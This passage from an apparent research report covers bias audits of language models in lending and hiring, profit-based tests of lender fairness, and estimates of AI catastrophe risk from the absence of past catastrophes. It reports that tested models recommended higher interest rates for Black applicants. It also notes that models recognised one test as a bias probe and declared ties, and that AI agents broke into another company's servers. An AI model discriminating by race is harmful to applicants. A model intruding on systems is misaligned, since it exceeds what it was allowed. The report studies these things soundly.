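| Name only | 1.3 percentage points | 10 basis points |
| City only | No clear gap | 6 basis points |
| Race stated, with the instruction to use no bias | None detected | 14 basis points |

Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for applicants with weaker credit. Bowen and colleagues ran the version with race stated on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more, partly because Meta's models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for 74 per cent of the Black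 applicants and nearly all of the white ones.

All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. The study is weak evidence about the 2023 generation because it includes only one model from that year, but it is good evidence that the direction of bias varies between language models.

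### Equal decisions from unequal internals

Tripathy and Buckmann (May 2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, found that applicants' names made almost no difference in a mortgage test. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, they gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of invented applications. The model approved 27.27 per cent of those with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named one in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

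Tripathy and Buckmann then examined how the model reached these decisions. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each representing the text as a long list of numbers. They subtracted the numbers for each white-named application from those for the matching Black-named one and averaged the results. The difference grew through most of Gemma's 48 layers and then almost vanished in the last one.

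To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's middle layers while the model processed 32 previously approved applications with white-associated names. At full strength, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the applications with Black-associated names were affected more, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 the method did not reliably change decisions.

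The experiment is good evidence that Gemma holds information associated with race that could change its decisions. It isn't evidence that the information does so in normal use, when the model's internal signals aren't multiplied by 40. To check this result, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But the difference between those names was much smaller to begin with, so multiplying it by the same amount changed the signals less. Regardless of these limits, a lender that changes the instructions or retrains a tiny part of the model can't rely on an earlier test, because Tripathy and Buckmann could also produce a racial gap in either of those ways.

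### How small a gap a test can detect

When a test finds no gap, the first thing to ask is how large a gap it would have missed. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test has a good chance of finding. Young and Matthews calculate it as

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within them. The figure of 2.80 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

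In the Gemma test, the two decisions differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs, which makes *s* about 0.12 and the minimum detectable difference about 0.9 percentage points. The test would therefore probably have detected a gap of 1.3 points, the size Bowen and colleagues found with names, but could easily have missed a half-point gap. With 100 pairs and the same share of differing decisions, the minimum detectable difference would have been 3.4 points.

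The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the application changes. Young and Matthews cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7 per cent of identical repeats. If changing the patient's name altered 9 per cent of its decisions, almost all of those changes would have happened anyway. Random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in the average gap, but they increase *s* and make a small gap harder to find.

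Random changes in decisions can also harm people without harming any group more than another. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. The same two models and a third then decided whether each complainant should get money. The gaps between groups were no more than half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites altered a fact that mattered, but decisions still differed among those that passed a check for this.

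In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, one of the more careful recent audits, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, varying only the names. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would look significant by chance at a 5 per cent threshold, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, none of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

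The researchers also checked whether their method could detect a gap by planting disparities of known size in the patient rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but could not distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. The models also tended to rank whichever candidate came first slightly higher, an effect about as large as any other the researchers measured. Someone who always listed white candidates first could mistake this for racial bias.

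A model may also respond to the test itself. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four candidates who differed only in name, the models always declared a tie, and when asked about the request's purpose, they usually described it as a test of bias. But they also declared a tie every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The ranking results therefore come from a disguised version of the test, in which the candidates also differed in quality.

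Young and Matthews got a similar result in medicine. They made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, some with the patient's race stated and some with only a name, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise, but their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. These audits make it unlikely that current models have large gaps on these tasks. But Bowen and colleagues found their largest gap when they stated the applicant's race explicitly, which neither of the newer mortgage and loan tests did.

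### Heckman's objection about variation

The economist James Heckman argued that even tests with perfectly matched applications can give misleading results if one group varies more than the other in qualities the researcher doesn't control. Suppose an employer wants anyone who scores above 100. The résumé accounts for 90 points, and the rest of the score comes from qualities such as reliability. These average zero points in both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 points among white applicants and 5 among Black applicants. Then 16 per cent of the white applicants score above 100 and only 2 per cent of the Black applicants do, although the employer applies the same standard to everyone and the groups are equally good on average.

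With résumés worth 110 points, the gap reverses, and 84 per cent of white applicants and 98 per cent of Black applicants pass. If the employer then takes 5 points off every Black applicant because of race, 84 per cent of each group pass, and the test shows no gap despite this discrimination.

Heckman's objection applies most directly to tests in which actors attend interviews, because the employer sees qualities that the researcher hasn't matched. An employer who has only a résumé can't see those qualities and can act only on a belief about how much they vary within each group. Treating someone differently because of a belief about their race is still disparate treatment, even if the belief is accurate. The gap measured in a résumé test is therefore a real effect of the name, but its size, or even its sign, may differ for stronger or weaker applications.

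Researchers can respond by varying the quality of the applications. In the example, raising the résumé from 90 to 95 points would roughly double the white success rate, from 16 to 31 per cent, but multiply the Black rate by seven, from 2 to 16 per cent. When Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out better and worse résumés, the better ones brought 30 per cent more callbacks for white names and no significant increase for Black names, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the example, and it is hard to explain if the groups differ only in how much they vary. The objection is also weaker for gaps in interest rates, because a rate has no single cut-off that an applicant passes or fails.

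### Names and social class

A name can suggest social class as well as race. An employer who rejects Lakisha may be assuming she comes from a poor family, and might also reject a white applicant whose name suggested the same. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for evidence that employers were inferring class from the names and found little. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their own design can't separate the two.

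Stating race directly avoids the class associations that names carry, though a reader could still infer class from the word "Black". In the mortgage experiment, stating race produced a much larger gap than names did, so class associations peculiar to names cannot explain most of that larger gap. Researchers can also vary class directly. In Priest's test, writing styles that suggested higher status or a college education brought more generous treatment, but the effects were tiny. The test used complaints to financial companies, so the result may not hold for loans.

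A test can also understate how differently a model treats people whose race is obvious from their dialect or a photograph. This happens when the model only weakly associates the names in the test with a racial group. Using many names for each group prevents one odd name from driving the result, but doesn't help if names in general are a weak signal of race.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection about race

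Paired tests fit a common legal definition of discrimination. Phenomenal World (2019) describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl supported his causal theory of discrimination with a ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this is the wrong question because it treats race as something that could be switched in a person who otherwise stays identical. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) objects that treating race this way reduces it to skin colour. Suppose a Black woman grew up on a street that the HOLC marked in red. Her address, her school and her parents' savings may all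 be partly a result of her family being Black. If a researcher imagines her as white but leaves those facts alone, much of what being Black has meant in her life remains, but if the researcher changes them too, the two applications no longer match.

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. On her view, researchers can't identify discrimination just by measuring a causal effect. They also need an account of what racial categories mean in the society they study and a moral theory of what is fair.

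Defenders of paired tests can reply that researchers change only what the decision-maker perceives, and that the decision-maker acts on perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view among researchers who study causal effects, and question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment. Suppose a loan officer reads a gap in employment as bad luck in a white applicant's file and as unreliability in a Black applicant's. His view of the employment record depends on race, even if he feels that he is judging only the record.

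A paired test would still detect this loan officer without any theory of race, because changing one word changed the decision. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is much stronger against someone who treats the absence of a gap as proof of fairness. For example, a lender that refuses everyone on a certain street because Black people live there would refuse both applicants in a pair with that address, so the measured gap would be zero.

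Her objection also matters when a test finds a gap, because someone still has to explain what is wrong with it. Gao and colleagues consider a model that favours Black names unfair in the same way as one that favours white names, since both fail to treat people equally. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group down could accept all of their measurements and still disagree, and testing more pairs would not settle the disagreement.

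### Estimating harm to real applicants

A well-run paired test can establish that a signal of race changed decisions under the test's conditions. The number of people harmed also depends on who uses the system, what information it receives and whether anyone follows its recommendations. Suppose a lender let GPT-4 Turbo decide 10,000 applications from Black applicants like those in the mortgage experiment. With race stated, the gap of 8.5 percentage points would mean 850 fewer approvals. There would be 130 fewer with only distinctive names, and perhaps no reduction with the instruction to use no bias.

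Bowen and colleagues estimate that if a lender followed the recommendations of the off-the-shelf language model they tested, a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than a comparable white applicant. No borrower in the experiment paid this extra interest, and the researchers don't expect lenders to use such a model to decide mortgages.

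Tests on real employers come closer to measuring actual harm, because the employers believed they were choosing between real candidates. But the researchers decided where to send the résumés, whereas real applicants may avoid employers with a bad reputation or apply through someone they know. Many real applicants also have names that give little hint of their race. A callback is only the first step towards a job, so the gap in callbacks could be larger or smaller than the gap in job offers.

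Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black people, women and older workers. A paired test of Workday's software could show whether a name changes its recommendations. To find out how many applicants lost a chance at a job, the parties would also need records of who applied, what the software recommended and what the employers did next.

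## What repayment and profit reveal about unfair pricing

A lender eventually learns which borrowers repay, and those repayments are evidence about how fairly it treated them. An outcome test for discrimination compares what happened after the decision, such as default or profit, across groups. The economist Gary Becker introduced the idea in 1957. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior*, Becker (1996) criticized studies of mortgage lending for comparing approval rates among similar applicants instead of testing whether loans to minorities were more profitable.

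Suppose a prejudiced bank lends to white applicants if it expects their loans to earn at least 1 per cent, but lends to Black applicants only if it expects at least 4 per cent. It turns away Black applicants whose loans would have earned 2 or 3 per cent. If the two groups of applicants are otherwise alike, its loans to Black borrowers will earn more on average than its loans to white borrowers. The bank makes less money than it could, because it gives up profitable loans to avoid people it dislikes.

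This test is attractive because, unlike regression adjustment, it doesn't require the analyst to know every fact the lender used, and modern lenders may use thousands. Repayments reflect all the facts that affect risk, whether or not anyone recorded them.

### Why default rates mislead

Default is the easiest outcome to compare. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is under 10 per cent. In group A, half the borrowers have a 2 per cent risk and half have 8 per cent. In group B, a quarter have a 2 per cent risk and three-quarters have 8 per cent.

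Group A: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 8) = 5 per cent default

Group B: (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 8) = 6.5 per cent default

The lender applied the same rule to both groups, though an analyst might infer that it relaxed its standard for group B. A double standard affects people at the margin, whom the lender only just accepts or only just refuses. An average also includes everyone comfortably inside the limit, so it can suggest a double standard where none exists. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

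The averages can also hide a double standard. Suppose the lender refused group B applicants with a 9 per cent risk, but would have accepted group A applicants with the same risk if there had been any. The borrowers and their default rates would be the same as before, so group B would still seem to have been treated more leniently, although the lender was stricter with it.

R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* argues that a group with higher default rates has no disparate impact problem. It quotes Becker, who once wrote that discriminating banks should see fewer defaults on loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than on loans to white ones. In his Nobel lecture, he called for more evidence, including the interest rates that borrowers paid. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*,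 found that infra-marginality could make outcome tests misleading in real data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

One remedy is to study the people at the margin. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated that mortgage borrowers who were barely approved defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. The marginal default rates were similar across groups, so they could not reject that the lenders were unprejudiced. But identifying marginal borrowers requires a natural experiment, such as applicants being assigned more or less at random to loan officers who differ in strictness. That comparison isn't possible when a lender's software decides every case.

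Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a remedy that needs less data. They infer discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a better repayment rate. Under a single standard, a generally riskier group should do worse on both measures, and a generally safer group better on both. A group that is approved less often but repays more reliably must therefore have faced a higher standard.

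This argument assumes that one group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. The assumption can fail when the lender can tell good risks from bad more easily in one group. Gaebler and Goel constructed an example in which a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. It lends to 38 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, and 67 per cent of borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 62 per cent in the second, even though both groups face the same standard. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in real data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches. They add that a failure could itself be suspicious, since lenders who practised redlining ignored information about individual applicants that would have separated good risks from bad.

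### Comparing profit instead

These remedies concern who gets a loan. When a lender charges different people different interest rates, an analyst can also ask whether each group's rates matched its risk. If the lender wants to earn 5 per cent on one-year loans and recovers nothing from borrowers who default, it should set the rate *r* for a borrower with default risk *p* so that

(1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) = 1.05

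A lender that sets interest rates to earn 5 per cent after defaults charges 7.1 per cent to someone with a 2 per cent risk of default and 14.1 per cent to someone with an 8 per cent risk. It then earns 5 per cent from both group A and group B, even though group B defaults more often. If it added a percentage point to the rate of everyone in group B, its return from that group would rise to about 5.9 per cent. Higher profit from one group is therefore a sign that the lender overcharged that group for its risk.

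A lender might earn more from Black borrowers because it dislikes them, because it overestimates their risk, or because they have few other places to borrow, so the extra profit doesn't reveal a motive. Becker was interested in the first reason. Under the legal standard that only creditworthiness justifies a difference in price, all three are objectionable.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) used profit to audit the online lender whose risk estimates were discussed earlier with adverse impact ratios. The company's software approves and prices personal loans with no human involved. The company gave the researchers repayment histories for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. Each borrower's race was inferred by BISG and gender from the first name.

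The researchers pooled the payments from each group and calculated the internal rate of return, the interest rate *i* at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out:

amount lent = Σ repayment in period *t* ÷ (1 + *i*)ᵗ

They expressed this as an annual rate that accounts for missed payments, the interest borrowers paid, and how soon the money came back.

| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
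|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The lender charged Black borrowers 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, but it earned less from them than from any other racial group in the table. The higher rates did not fully cover their additional defaults, so their loans were relatively cheap for their level of risk. Someone who saw only the interest rates would probably suspect overcharging, and reasonably so, since Bartlett and colleagues had found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages for reasons other than credit risk.

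For women, looking only at rates would lead to the opposite mistake, because the pricing would seem fair. They paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less, so their loans earned the lender 0.8 points more. The results for Hispanic borrowers show why the researchers did not simply compare defaults. These borrowers defaulted noticeably more often than white borrowers, but they also paid more, and the lender's returns from the two groups were similar.

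### Risk, shopping and the pandemic

The lender sets a higher target return for riskier loans to compensate for the uncertainty, whereas the comparison assumes that it wants the same return from everyone. Under the lender's policy, lower profits from Black borrowers and men would be consistent with fair pricing if those borrowers were safer, but their loans had some of the highest target returns, and the lender lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Fair pricing should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than average, so this check strengthens the result.

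Borrowers also choose among offers. If Black applicants and men compared lenders more carefully and accepted only bargains, their completed loans would earn little even if the offers had been fair. To check this, Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They fitted an equation to the 2019 loans that predicted return from the borrower's risk, the loan size and the interest rate. They then used it to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan first requested. By this estimate, loans to Black applicants and men would still have been the least profitable.

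This second check is weaker than the first. Only 14.7 per cent of approved applicants accepted an offer, so the researchers had to estimate returns for the large majority who never borrowed. Interest rates had also risen, from an average of 19.6 per cent on the 2019 loans to 25.4 per cent on the offers accepted in the later period.

Profit also depends on events that a lender can't foresee when it sets prices. Three-year loans from 2019 ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. If Black borrowers lost their jobs more often than anyone could have predicted, their loans would have earned less even if the lender had judged every risk correctly at the time. The repayment records from this one set of loans can't rule that out. But Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women, which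 makes the pandemic less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Errors in the risk score

Coots and colleagues traced the profit gaps to miscalibration. A risk score is calibrated for a group if, at each level of predicted risk, members of that group default at the predicted rate. For example, 10 per cent of women with a predicted risk of 10 per cent should default.

The lender withheld its own score but supplied the inputs, which the researchers used to train a "blind" model that ignored race and gender. The model predicted default risk accurately for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but its predictions were noticeably too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. Because the lender's real score may differ from this reconstruction, the researchers also compared borrowers charged the same interest rate, whom the lender presumably considered equally risky.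 Among these, Black borrowers defaulted more than white borrowers, and women defaulted less than men.

A model can make this mistake even when its developers are careful. Suppose that among people with identical files, 10 per cent of white borrowers and 14 per cent of Black borrowers default, and that a quarter of these people are Black. A race-blind model can't tell the two groups apart, so its best prediction is 11 per cent for everybody, which is too high for the white borrowers and too low for the Black ones. The files might not show, for example, whether a borrower has relatives who can help with a payment in a bad month. Coots and colleagues offer this as one of many possible causes, and their data can't identify the real one.

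They then trained an "aware" model that also used the race and gender estimates, and its predictions were accurate for every group. The lender's usual measures of accuracy would barely have shown the difference. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model rated the defaulter as riskier 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the aware model.

The researchers estimate that switching to the aware model would lower the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and by half a point for men. It would raise approval by 1 point for the other racial groups and by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would barely change for everyone else. For a Black borrower with an average-sized loan, the increase would cost roughly $130 over three years. The researchers give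 these figures only as an illustration, because it would be illegal for a lender to use such a model.

### Discrimination that leaves profits equal

The audit covers prices but not approvals. If a lender refused half of its Black applicants at random and offered fair terms to the rest, its loans would be equally profitable across groups, and the profit test would not detect the discrimination. The audit's finding that Black borrowers got favourable prices is therefore no evidence about how the audited lender treated the people it refused.

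The race labels were also inferred, so Coots and colleagues think the true gaps may be larger than the ones they measured. Another weakness is that the results come from a single lender. The researchers expect similar errors elsewhere because many lenders use credit scores that have them too, but they acknowledge that the size and direction of the errors could vary with the product and the borrowers. The mortgage studies are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

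Within these limits the audit is strong evidence, and it is especially useful because it contradicted what interest rates alone suggested. An investigator who looked only at rates would have focused on the wrong racial group. Three years of repayments were enough to correct that mistake and to raise a suspicion about gender that could not be seen in the rates.

### Blind treatment or equal prices for equal risk

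People who accept these results could still disagree about whether the lender's pricing is fair. One view is that two applicants with identical files should get the same price whatever their race or gender. Another is that two applicants who pose the same risk should get the same price. In the example above, the lender would have to price everyone at 11 per cent risk under the first view, but price the white borrowers at 10 per cent risk and the Black borrowers at 14 per cent under the second. No set of prices can satisfy both views while applicants with identical files pose different risks.

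Investigators take a side in this dispute when they choose a test, because two tests run perfectly can give opposite verdicts on the same lender. A paired test that changed only the applicant's stated race would find a gap in the aware model but not in the blind model, which never uses race. A profit test would find a gap in the blind model and little or none in the aware one.

Defenders of blind pricing can argue that the aware model makes a reliable Black borrower pay for the defaults of strangers. If the missing fact is family wealth, the model may also charge her for the effects of past discrimination, including redlining. But blind pricing makes women at this lender pay for risk they don't pose, and makes safer borrowers cover some of the losses on riskier ones. Accuracy alone can't justify a model that uses gender, to help women, but ignores race, to avoid hurting Black borrowers. A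 better argument for it would be that lenders should avoid adding to the burdens of disadvantaged groups, which is a third view of fairness.

Another view is that a lender should make mistakes about each group equally often. Suppose a calibrated score divides applicants into those with a 5 per cent risk of default and those with a 30 per cent risk, and the lender refuses the high-risk applicants. Group A has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk applicants, and group B has 500 of each. In group A, 760 + 140 = 900 applicants would repay, and the lender refuses 140 of them, or 16 per cent. In group B, 475 + 350 = 825 would repay, and the lender refuses 350 of them, or 42 per cent. A given score implies the same risk in both groups, but an applicant who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B.

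This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) explains that if two groups default at different rates overall, no imperfect predictor can be calibrated for both and also have equal error rates across the groups, both for refusing people who would repay and for accepting people who won't. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that the conflict largely remains even if only a weighted sum of the two error rates has to match.

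American law has not settled the matter either. When Coots and colleagues wrote, the blind model's unequal prices could have counted as disparate impact, while using race and gender to correct them would have been disparate treatment. The July 2026 rule removes the first legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not the second. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the official commentary now covers neutral criteria only if a lender designed or applied them as stand-ins for a protected trait, intending to favour or harm people. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the biggest effects in areas that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover, including personal loans like the ones in this audit, though state laws against disparate impact still apply.

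Better data could reduce the conflict. If lenders found lawful information that explained why identical files carry different risks, a blind model could be accurate for every group. Coots and colleagues don't know what that information would be or whether it could be collected. If it improved predictions only because it tracked race, the dispute over blind treatment would return. Data from another million loans would let a lender estimate the 10 and 14 per cent more precisely, but the two borrowers would still have identical files, and someone would still have to decide whether they should pay the same price.

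## What can be inferred from a catastrophe that has not happened

A lender that misjudges its borrowers finds out within a few years, when some of them stop paying. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such correction, because none has happened so far. Some treat this as a sign that the danger is small, but others reply that we would also have seen no catastrophe if one were about to happen.

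### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Suppose that each year since then is an independent trial with the same probability *p* of catastrophe, so that the chance of four clean years is (1 − *p*)⁴. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which people would get through four years only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

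The record therefore excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above about 53 per cent. This figure and the others in this subsection are simple arithmetic. The record is little help in distinguishing between much lower risks. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 96.1 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99.96 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent. The record favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.04, so a person who began with even odds between the two should now give the lower one a probability of 51 per cent. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1.

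If a lender receives 5,000 applications from each of two groups and denies 20 per cent of one and 17 per cent of the other, its files alone are enough to estimate the gap at 3 percentage points, give or take 1.5, though the cause may still be in dispute. By contrast, four years of the whole world's experience with AI leave a range from zero to 53 per cent for the risk of catastrophe.

Dividing the time more finely doesn't lower the upper bound on annual risk. Forty-eight months without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about 6 per cent a month, which compounds to the same 53 per cent a year. Counting billions of harmless chatbot conversations doesn't lower it either, because the tiny bound for each conversation compounds over a year's conversations to the same annual figure.

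A record without catastrophes can be informative if it is long enough. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which by the same formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 a year for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. People faced those dangers throughout that time, but they have had advanced AI for only a few years, so their survival can't give a similarly low bound for the risk from AI.

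### Challenger's earlier flights

Even the 53 per cent bound relies too heavily on the record, because it treats the four years as repeats of one trial. The first version of ChatGPT answered questions and could not act on other computers. By July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, had broken into another company's servers. If only the past year's systems could have caused a catastrophe, there has been one relevant trial, and the upper bound rises to 95 per cent. Next year's systems have no record. The risk may also be falling, if developers are improving their safeguards faster than their models are becoming dangerous, but the absence of a catastrophe is not enough to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

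*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate the danger of relying on past success. Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch, in 1986. According to the paper, those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. By the formula above, nine successful flights are compatible with a risk of up to 28 per cent per launch. Adding the other shuttles' flights brings the total to 24 and lowers the bound to 12 per cent, which would still be an alarming risk for the crew.

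The tenth launch also differed from the earlier ones because it took place on an unusually cold morning, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed. Engineers had already found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Casper and colleagues draw the lesson that a narrow focus on empirical evidence would be the way to bring about a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. But the damaged seals were also empirical evidence, and the mistake was to give them less weight than the number of safe landings, which was weaker evidence.

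### What survivors can observe

A record of survival may be even weaker evidence, because nobody can observe their own extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads scientists to systematically underestimate how often natural catastrophes that leave no observers happen. Scientists use traces of past events to estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions, but a catastrophe that wipes out all observers, or prevents them from evolving, leaves nobody to find its traces.

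Ćirković had already described the effect with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe strikes a planet, and *Q* the probability that the planet has observers afterwards. If planets that escape always have observers, then

P(past catastrophe | observers) = *PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe (*P*) is 50 per cent, and the probability that a planet has observers after one (*Q*) is 10 per cent. Of 1,000 planets, 500 escape the catastrophe and 500 suffer it, but only 50 of those 500 have observers afterwards. Observers therefore live on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or about 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times the one observers would infer from their planets' histories, a ratio Ćirković calls the anthropic overconfidence parameter.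 As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit.

The asteroid impact that helped end the age of the dinosaurs may be an example of this selection. A smaller impact might have let the dinosaurs survive, and a larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans too. Only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes would have led to humans, so that impact is poor evidence of how often asteroids of other sizes hit Earth.

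Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that any of this creates a bias like survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the risk of starting a company by looking only at companies that still exist. The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Of 1,000 dangerous planets, where *P* is 50 per cent, 500 have observers and a clean record, compared with 990 of 1,000 safe planets, where *P* is 1 per cent. If observers count their existence as evidence, a clean record is about twice as likely on a safe planet. They would reach the same ratio if catastrophes killed nobody, so there is no bias to correct. If they take their existence for granted, they compare only inhabited planets. Clean records are found on 500 of the 550 inhabited dangerous planets and 990 of the 991 inhabited safe ones. A clean record is then only 1.1 times as likely on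 a safe planet, and the anthropic shadow reappears.

A well-known philosophical example favours Thomas's conclusion. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The recent history of AI is more like his situation than the age of the dinosaurs is, because people were already alive in 2022 and could have died since.

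For AI, the dispute over whether our survival counts as evidence makes very little difference. If it does, four years without extinction favour an annual extinction risk of 0.01 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of 1.04, and if it doesn't, the factor is 1. The anthropic shadow, which hides catastrophes that leave no observers, doesn't hide those short of extinction, since billions of people would have noticed if AI had killed a hundred million others.

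In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark considered fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. They argued that the Earth's survival proves little by itself, since observers can only live on planets that have survived. To avoid this problem, they used the date the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they derived an upper bound of about one such catastrophe per billion years.

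Their bound covers only catastrophes unrelated to human activity. It can still reassure physicists about particle accelerators, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions naturally for billions of years. It offers no similar reassurance about AI, which has no comparable natural precedent.

### From small events to large ones

Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physical theory and extrapolating from many small impacts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. They can also search for the asteroids directly.

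The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that scientists can estimate the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid but not the chance that people would deflect it. The chance of extinction depends on both, so the asteroid estimate covers only part of the risk.

To illustrate extrapolation without a reliable theory, titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The frequency of attacks fell in a regular way as the number of deaths per attack increased. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously, because the trend holds over a thousandfold range of deaths and the extrapolation goes roughly ten million times further. Over those seven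 additional tenfold increases in deaths, attacks become 10 million times rarer if each increase makes them ten times rarer, but 100 trillion times rarer if each makes them a hundred times rarer. The slope in the real data varied considerably over the 50 years, so the choice of period could change the answer enormously.

A similar analysis of deaths caused by AI would be worse, because there are far too few to establish a trend. titotal adds that a low estimate would describe current technology, while the worry is about future systems. Deaths from bad medical advice and from a loss of control over AI may also have entirely different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the same trend.

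### From broken parts to whole accidents

Nuclear engineers had a problem closer to AI's, because their technology was young and had produced too few serious accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The US regulator's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used this approach to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

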